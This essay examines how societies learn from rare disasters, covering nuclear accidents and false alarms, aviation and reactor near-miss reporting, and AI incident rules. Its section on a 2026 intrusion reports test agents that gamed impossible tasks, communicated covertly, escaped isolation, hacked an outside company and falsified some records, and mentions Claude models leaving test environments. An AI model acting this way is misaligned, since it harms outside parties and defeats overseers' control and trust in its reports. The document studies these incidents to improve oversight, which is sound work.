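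Releasing a product in stages works best when faults appear quickly and visibly. CrowdStrike's mistake would have shown up on the first few hundred computers. But by the 3/n rule, testers need about 300,000 requests without a dangerous error to be 95 percent confident that a model makes such errors less than once in 100,000 requests. They must also be able to recognise the errors, and their requests must resemble the ones that users will make.

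A flaw in an AI model is also harder to correct. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the missing value and supply it. A modern AI model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and developers can rarely identify the few that caused a mistake. They can retrain the model or block certain requests, but then they have to test again whether the flaw is gone.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone within minutes, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also does not reverse the payments, diagnoses or changes to other software that people have already made with its help.

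## How have nuclear weapons been governed without learning from a nuclear war?

There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody can study one the way CrowdStrike's engineers could study the file left behind when their mistake crashed millions of computers. Governments have instead relied on theory and on smaller events, such as tests, accidents and crises, to decide how to build these weapons, who may fire them and how many to keep. People still disagree about which of these decisions, if any, prevented a war.

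### What people had seen

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each in August 1945, when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. People rebuilt both cities, and doctors have followed the survivors' health ever since, learning much of what they know about radiation and cancer. The bombings showed what one small nuclear weapon does to a city, but they provide little help in predicting a war in which two governments fire hundreds of much larger weapons while guessing at each other's intentions.

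Nuclear-armed countries have fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025, but none has used a nuclear weapon against another. Countries have set off more than two thousand bombs in tests, about a quarter of them in the open air.

Even a test could go badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was 15 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but the explosion turned some of it into extra fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

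Within five weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not agree to stop tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water until 1963. By then scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. This was ordinary trial and error, because each test did limited harm, which people could measure as it built up. The correction was only partial, since countries moved their tests underground and carried out well over a thousand more.

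The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a faster change. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline, and they opened it that August. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, their leaders used it to explain what their fleets were doing.

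### Theory in place of a war

Delays in sending messages were easy to notice, but a crisis that ends peacefully gives much less evidence about which weapons make war more likely, so strategists worked that out through theoretical reasoning.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 destroys about 50 of the other's missiles and has none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 20 missiles. It destroys about 75 missiles and has 80 left against the other country's 25. With the same number of missiles as before, each country now has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and knows that the other does too.

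Strategists call a situation without this temptation strategic stability. This idea was an argument for putting missiles in submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find. It also appears in the preamble to START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. But *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the two governments never shared a theory of stability, and that each used its own version to justify the cuts it wanted from the other. The calculations about silos are sound, but we can't tell from them how frightened leaders will behave.

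War games added human decisions to the calculations. In Proud Prophet, an American war game held in 1983, limited nuclear strikes intended to make the other side stop led to all-out war. The result was useful, although Americans played the Soviet leaders. In the same year, scientists used computer models to argue that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that had taken no part in the war. Researchers still dispute how severe the cooling would be, so nobody can set a reliable upper limit on the harm.

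In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) asked whether the two governments had learned anything from their experience with nuclear weapons. He distinguished simple learning, or finding better ways to reach the same goals, from complex learning, or changing the goals after seeing that they conflict. He found learning, to different degrees, in all five areas he examined: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces.

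Some of Nye's evidence is about officers who drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, wrote that it was a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve a political purpose. A lieutenant colonel called Rybkin replied that ruling out victory led to "moral disarmament". Nye also reports that the American air force accepted that missiles on trains could be safe enough in their garrisons after watching the Soviets base missiles that way. These people changed their minds or tried to change other people's, but it is harder to say whether they came closer to the truth, because only a war could have contradicted some of their beliefs.

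### Goldsboro and the safety of the bombs

Accidents with single weapons gave engineers firmer evidence. In the late 1950s the United States began using "sealed-pit" bombs, with the nuclear material built in. Earlier bombs were safe in an obvious way because crews kept the nuclear material separate until they needed it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1958 briefing in which an officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

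On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. The break-up pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, its parachute opened, and it went through almost the whole sequence that normally precedes an explosion. One switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented the explosion. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its main battery never started. Its impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but broke the contacts inside.

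Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, reviewed the accident in 1969. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described the risk as negligible partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate for a bomb to explode. The crash defeated all of the first bomb's protections except this switch, which worked as its designers intended, but the second bomb showed that a crash could defeat the switch too.

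A single accidental explosion might have led to more. A 1959 Sandia study warned that people might mistake it for the start of a war. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022) that scientists also worried that one bomb could set off others stored nearby, which they called the "popcorn" problem.

More bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium. After Thule, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert. Engineers developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, and devices that complete the arming circuit only when they sense the conditions of a real launch. When the engineers called these devices "goofproofers", air force officers replied that their personnel did not goof off.

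A review after the crashes also set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. By the 3/n rule, confirming by waiting that the arsenal met this limit would take about three million years without an explosion.

In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not calculate how unsafe some existing weapons would be in a fire or a crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. In 1974 Sandia's vice president asked for seven types of weapon to be retired or repaired, and Stevens describes the response as mostly delay. He says officials also avoided questions about the warhead on a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. The defence secretary, Richard Cheney, did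 not permanently ban loading the missile in peacetime until 1990, after testimony to Congress and a newspaper story.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, the bomber force's headquarters and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile launch. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and radar stations saw no missiles.

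Software that simulated an attack had somehow moved from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. The most famous story about that night, that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from waking the president, is also doubtful. Notes by Brzezinski's assistant suggest that Brzezinski may have confused two different alarms.

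NORAD afterwards made sure that training tapes could not run on the main system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The next failure had a different cause. NORAD's computers regularly sent other headquarters a message with the number of missiles launched, normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, so the message reported first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and three days later the false warning returned. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), recorded that some crews started their engines again.

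The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and a poorly designed message, but the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. He warned that an unrelated fault might cause another alarm, but promised that the people reading the data would ensure there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to make such a judgement on 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false reports. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors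 might have dismissed the alarm even if he had believed it. But because of his report, they did not have to decide within minutes how to respond.

### Did the organisations learn?

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American records while researching his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the organisations in charge often failed to learn. He found that the 1979 alarm, in which a simulated attack got mixed up with real warnings, had a forerunner during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

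Sagan thinks such repetition has organisational causes. When a command blames a cheap chip or a careless technician, it can replace the part or the person without changing its own design. Secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing the pattern. Safeguards can also interact in ways that cause new accidents, as Wildavsky and Nichols said about reactors.

Brown's defenders could answer that every one of these alarms ended harmlessly because radars and satellites provided a check on the computers, and people checked both. NORAD had also learned something by the second American alarm, in June 1980, when it sent up no fighters and the president's command aircraft taxied but did not take off.

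The disagreement is mostly about whether the safeguards would fail independently. If four safeguards fail independently, each once in ten alarms, all four fail together once in 10,000 alarms. In a crisis they may not be independent, because the same fear can make every officer more likely to believe the warning on the screen. Sagan points out that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation could have ended differently. The calm of 1979 was one reason to doubt that year's alarm, so the incident is a poor test of what would happen in a crisis. Petrov's case is better evidence for the defenders because it happened at a tense time, but it is only one case, and its outcome depended heavily on who was on duty.

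Neither side has good evidence about how two warning systems would react to each other. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers getting ready and prepare their own forces, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

On balance, Sagan has the better case about learning, because he can point to repeated mistakes and to repairs that officials put off for years. The defenders are right that the systems were good enough to keep the alarms that occurred from leading to nuclear war.

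### Luck and eighty quiet years

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Benoît Pelopidas (2017) argues that leaders are dangerously overconfident in their ability to control nuclear crises. He rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. His main historical case is France's changing interpretation of the Cuban missile crisis, because he finds this overconfidence especially strong there.

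The Cuban crisis also shows the role of luck. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. American leaders could not manage dangers they did not know about, so they had to depend on Soviet officers and chance for these weapons to stay unused.

Remembering a lucky escape may still help. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Tyrus Kalanyos studies the 1983 war scare and finds that leaders who feel they have been lucky can become more careful. Pelopidas worries about those who credit the same escape to good management.

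In *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, Jeffrey Knopf (2024) lists four common explanations for the absence of nuclear war: deterrence, the weapons' lack of military usefulness, a moral taboo, and luck. He thinks each is partly right. The explanations lead to different policies. Someone who credits deterrence will want weapons that are ready to fire, while someone who credits luck will want more time between an alarm and a launch. The historical record cannot settle the argument because there are no nuclear wars to compare with the years of peace.

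We also can't infer much about the yearly risk from the record. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and they have not fought a nuclear war in those 77 years. The table is based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
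| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |

The years without a nuclear war make a yearly risk of 3 percent look unlikely, but they can hardly distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Such a record is only twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. That is weak evidence for deciding between them, even though war this century is probable at the higher risk and improbable at the lower.

The record is weaker evidence than the number of years suggests, because the risk varies from year to year. If nearly all the danger came in ten serious crises, the record consists of ten trials instead of 77. Ten crises without a nuclear war are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to 26 percent in each. The world has also changed since most of those crises. Nicholas Wheeler and Phil Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that, with more nuclear rivals and new technologies,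 governments can no longer rely on the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a while, but Donald Trump turned him down, and in December no negotiations were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The president of the UN General Assembly, quoted in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), said that these arsenals were under no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

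The American government wants China in any new treaty, but China has long answered that the countries with much larger arsenals should cut first. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, counts about 4,400 usable warheads in Russia, 3,700 in the United States and 620 in China. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals.

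More modest agreements have lasted better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still warn each other of certain missile launches and run centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the American alert was not aimed at it. Many of these measures deal with the kinds of misunderstanding that had already frightened both governments, while the treaty limits depended more on theories of stability. The measures may have lasted only because neither side has to give up weapons to exchange messages, rather than because lessons from experience last longer.

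### How far the precedent applies to AI

Like nuclear planners, people who worry about catastrophic AI accidents have to work from theory, tests and smaller failures, because the worst case has never happened. The nuclear record suggests that this can produce real improvements, such as the hotline and safer bombs. But officials in the 1970s put off repairs because the explosion those repairs were meant to prevent had not happened, and people working on AI could make the same mistake.

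The differences between nuclear weapons and AI mostly make AI harder to govern. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large and expensive plants to make. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium. Advanced computer chips are AI's nearest equivalent to these materials, but anyone who gets a trained model's file can copy it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and seismometers can detect even most underground tests, whereas harmful use of an AI system may look like ordinary computer traffic.

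Governments also avoid nuclear war by keeping the weapons unused, whereas companies build AI systems for millions of people to use every day. This daily use gives developers far more small failures to study than nuclear planners had, but it also creates far more chances for a large failure.

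## Can near misses take the place of disasters?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the false alarms at NORAD. Commercial aviation and nuclear power have programmes that collect near misses, so people can study the causes of disasters without waiting for one. These programmes work well when the danger is already partly understood, but less well when it is new. People also often take a near miss as a sign that they are safe.

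### Reports from pilots

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. A NASA presentation (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told their company, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines.

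In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports before sharing them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may not use a report to punish its sender unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. The programme's director told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that in 36 years and a million reports, the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality.

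By 2017 the system had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports (NASA, 2017). It received 91,970 reports in 2016 alone. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in the yearly total may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more people are willing to report.

The director credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during take-off, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet. Evidence for the rule also came from a 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed more than 70 people after idle talk distracted the crew. A crash can reveal a fault like this, but it takes many reports to show how common it is.

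### How close did a reactor come?

In 1978, a review group recommended studying precursors, which are events that complete part of a known path to a serious accident. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, but only after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

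Three Mile Island had an unusually close precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both plants urged it to warn other operators, but it had not done so by the time the same mistake destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

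The programme's analysts start from the reports that plants must send to the NRC. There were 165 in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The analysts screened out 141 of them and examined the other 24. For each event, they estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged, which is called the conditional core damage probability.

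Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The analysts give the broken generator a failure probability of 1, because it has already failed, and use ordinary failure rates for everything else. If the other generator fails 5 percent of the time, a steam-driven pump fails 10 percent of the time, and workers fail to restore power soon enough 20 percent of the time, the conditional probability of core damage is:

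1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

With both generators working, it would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.00005, so the broken generator made the storm twenty times as dangerous. A real analysis adds up the probabilities of many such paths.

The analysts also examine faults that no storm exposed. If the generator was broken for 30 days at a plant that loses the grid once in 25 years on average, the chance of losing the grid in that time was about 0.0033. Multiplying this by the extra danger of 0.00095 gives an increase in core damage probability of about three in a million. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The broken generator therefore counts as a precursor even without a storm, and would count as a significant one if the storm came.

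Davis-Besse had a significant precursor of a different kind in 2002. After inspectors found cracks in the fittings on top of another plant's reactor vessel, the NRC asked similar plants to check theirs by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the NRC to let it wait until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than 15 centimetres deep through the vessel's steel lid. A steel lining about a centimetre thick, which was not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure. NRC analysts estimated that this and other faults at the plant had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000. If the risk in an ordinary year is one in 20,000, that is 120 years' worth of risk. An NRC report covering a later decade still lists it as the most recent significant precursor.

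The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the results for 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005.

| Conditional probability of core damage | Number of events above it |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Adding up these probabilities roughly estimates how many cores the same events would damage on average. Three Mile Island counts as 1, because its core did melt. The three worst events then account for at least two-thirds of the total, so near misses are heavy-tailed too. The events other than Three Mile Island add up to at least a quarter of a damaged core. Near misses can therefore provide evidence about the rate of meltdowns that a count of meltdowns could not.

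### What precursors leave out

These calculations include only the paths to disaster that analysts have thought of. An analyst using the Reactor Safety Study, which overlooked cable fires, would have given the smouldering insulation at Browns Ferry almost no weight. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If both generators use the same contaminated fuel, the second will probably fail whenever the first does, and the true danger in the example is up to twenty times the calculated danger.

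Minor events may also have different causes from major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for each serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. On 20 April 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without a serious injury. That night gas rose up the well and exploded, killing eleven people. The crew's good habits with ladders and heavy tools had helped prevent falls and crushed fingers, but managers could learn very little about the well from that safety record.

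### Why people feel safer after a near miss

Even a relevant near miss is useful only if people recognise it as one. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Each participant judged a spacecraft project manager who had made the same questionable decisions, but whose mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

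In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather. Everyone received the same figures on the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley's published screens show that one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose a driver thinks a storm's chance of wrecking a rover is equally likely to be 10 percent or 40 percent, so she estimates the danger at 25 percent. After three rovers survive storms, her estimate should fall to about 17 percent, because three survivals are more likely if the true figure is 10 percent. But if she already knows that the figure is 40 percent, the three escapes should not change her estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation and still concluded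 that near misses lower the danger people feel, as distinct from the probability they would calculate.

Whether a near miss makes people more careful also depends on how it looks to them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions. When the description made it obvious how close the damage had come, people saw the escape as a disaster that almost happened and took more precautions.

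James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz had noticed the same ambiguity in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). Each time a pilot avoids a collision, this is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. The three suggested that organisations with few disasters to learn from can either examine a single event in much more detail, from several points of view, or work out what would have happened if small things had gone differently. The precursor programme does the second with numbers. March and his colleagues warned that members of an organisation can come to agree on a false account of an event.

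### Organisations that cannot afford the first error

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations that try never to make certain errors, because they might not get another chance after the first. They studied American air traffic control, a power company and two aircraft carriers. In ordinary conditions, the carriers' crews followed the chain of command and written procedures. When many planes were landing at once, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

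Such organisations go to great lengths to make reporting worthwhile. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent the ship's planes to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor's officers praised him at a ceremony.

Paul Schulman studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California for *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993). He found that its departments understood the plant in different ways and constantly questioned each other's plans before work began. This was slow, but it gave the staff a chance to notice problems that a single department would have missed.

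These cases show that people can run a dangerous technology for years with very few serious errors, but they are weaker evidence that people can do so from the start. The American navy and marines lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone. Crashes like these, each a bounded harm, taught them much of what made carriers safe. Carriers and reactors also change slowly, so the crew's knowledge stays useful for decades, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months.

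### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses a computer to carry out a task over many steps. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other.

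Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

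Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The attack could not have improved their results, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring did not contain.

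The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The harm was small compared with that of most attacks described earlier. But the incident included several steps of a scenario that AI researchers had long worried about, in which AI systems escape their restrictions, work together and act against outsiders without anyone directing them.

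It also had its own precursors. Agents had begun leaving each other messages on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' heavy use disabled an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to communicate. As at NORAD, repairing the failed part did not solve the wider problem. The managers running the response did not yet know how much the agents were cooperating.

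The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. It later found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In July it was monitoring much of its other work, but not these tests.

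OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Besides pausing some training, it now requires monitoring when its stronger models are tested and has set clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's response in August treated the incident as a disaster that almost happened, whereas the advice on 27 June was closer to how most of Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the lucky manager.

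In July, Anthropic reported incidents like OpenAI's, saying its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### What the investigators could not answer

Wijk and colleagues had far more detail than most accident investigators do, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that it made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the records, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

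OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave several questions out of the inquiry, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. METR had listed both among the questions that a full investigation should cover, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The second question is the nearest equivalent to the one the NRC's analysts ask about reactors. No AI incident scheme appears to require an answer to it, numerical or otherwise.

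A number would be hard to produce. Nuclear engineers know the main ways a reactor core can be damaged and have decades of failure rates for pumps and generators. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. But AI developers can restart a model from the same point and see what else it might have done. OpenAI did something like this after the incident and found that the model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

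Even if 3,000 reruns of one agent produced nothing worse than the original incident, the 3/n rule would still allow a chance of up to one in 1,000 that an agent does something worse. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so could then be as high as 70 percent. The agents at OpenAI were not independent, however, since they copied methods from each other. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises a rerun as a test.

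### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the limit is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires harm that has already happened. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The only part that resembles a near-miss rule covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

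California said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). So the law did not require a report of one of the most informative AI incidents so far. The public knows the details because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI chose to publish its findings and give outsiders access.

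In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident also focuses on actual harm, such as deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of essential services. A voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering the Hugging Face case, because it asks companies to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. It is less clear how these duties apply to a research model that no customer uses.

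From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the incidents reported to it. This summary will help people count incidents but may not help another developer avoid a particular mistake. NASA also removes names, but it publishes individual accounts and sends alerts about specific hazards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

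OpenAI has since asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Such a rule would cover an intrusion like the one in July, even if nobody was hurt. It would not clearly cover the messages that agents left for each other inside OpenAI's own systems in May, which gave the company its best chance to prevent the attack.

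## Do societies keep the lessons of disasters they survive?

A society can survive a disaster, find out what caused it and still be just as exposed to the next one. Disasters can lead to attention, a changed rule or a lasting fall in risk. A hearing can end without a new rule, and a new rule can lapse or fail to work, though people often take one of these outcomes as a sign of the others. Attention is the easiest of the three to measure, and a lasting fall in risk is the hardest, especially when disasters are rare.

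### Seven floods

Between 1118 and 1845, seven extreme floods struck the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) uses these floods to measure how long communities stay cautious. The study calculates the height above the nearest watercourse of 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of the floods or the 50 years after it.

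In the 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements on higher ground than before, but in the next 25 years they went back to about the old level. The researchers think the caution lasted only while people who had seen the flood were still alive. The seven floods were at least 61 years apart, so the caution had always worn off before the next one.

It is less clear that the floods caused the move uphill. The researchers used the rest of the country as a comparison, and settlements there moved uphill even more. Their explanation is that the great floods affected much of central Europe. This is plausible, but it means they had no unflooded region for comparison. People who returned to the river had not necessarily forgotten the floods either. A village needs water every day and may face an extreme flood only once in several generations, so its founders could have known the danger and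 accepted it. Safe land was also running out as the population grew.

Fanta and colleagues note that people founding settlements knew they should build higher but did not know exactly how high, because they had no record of how far floodwater had reached. Systematic flood mapping came mostly in the twentieth century.

### Rockets and medicines

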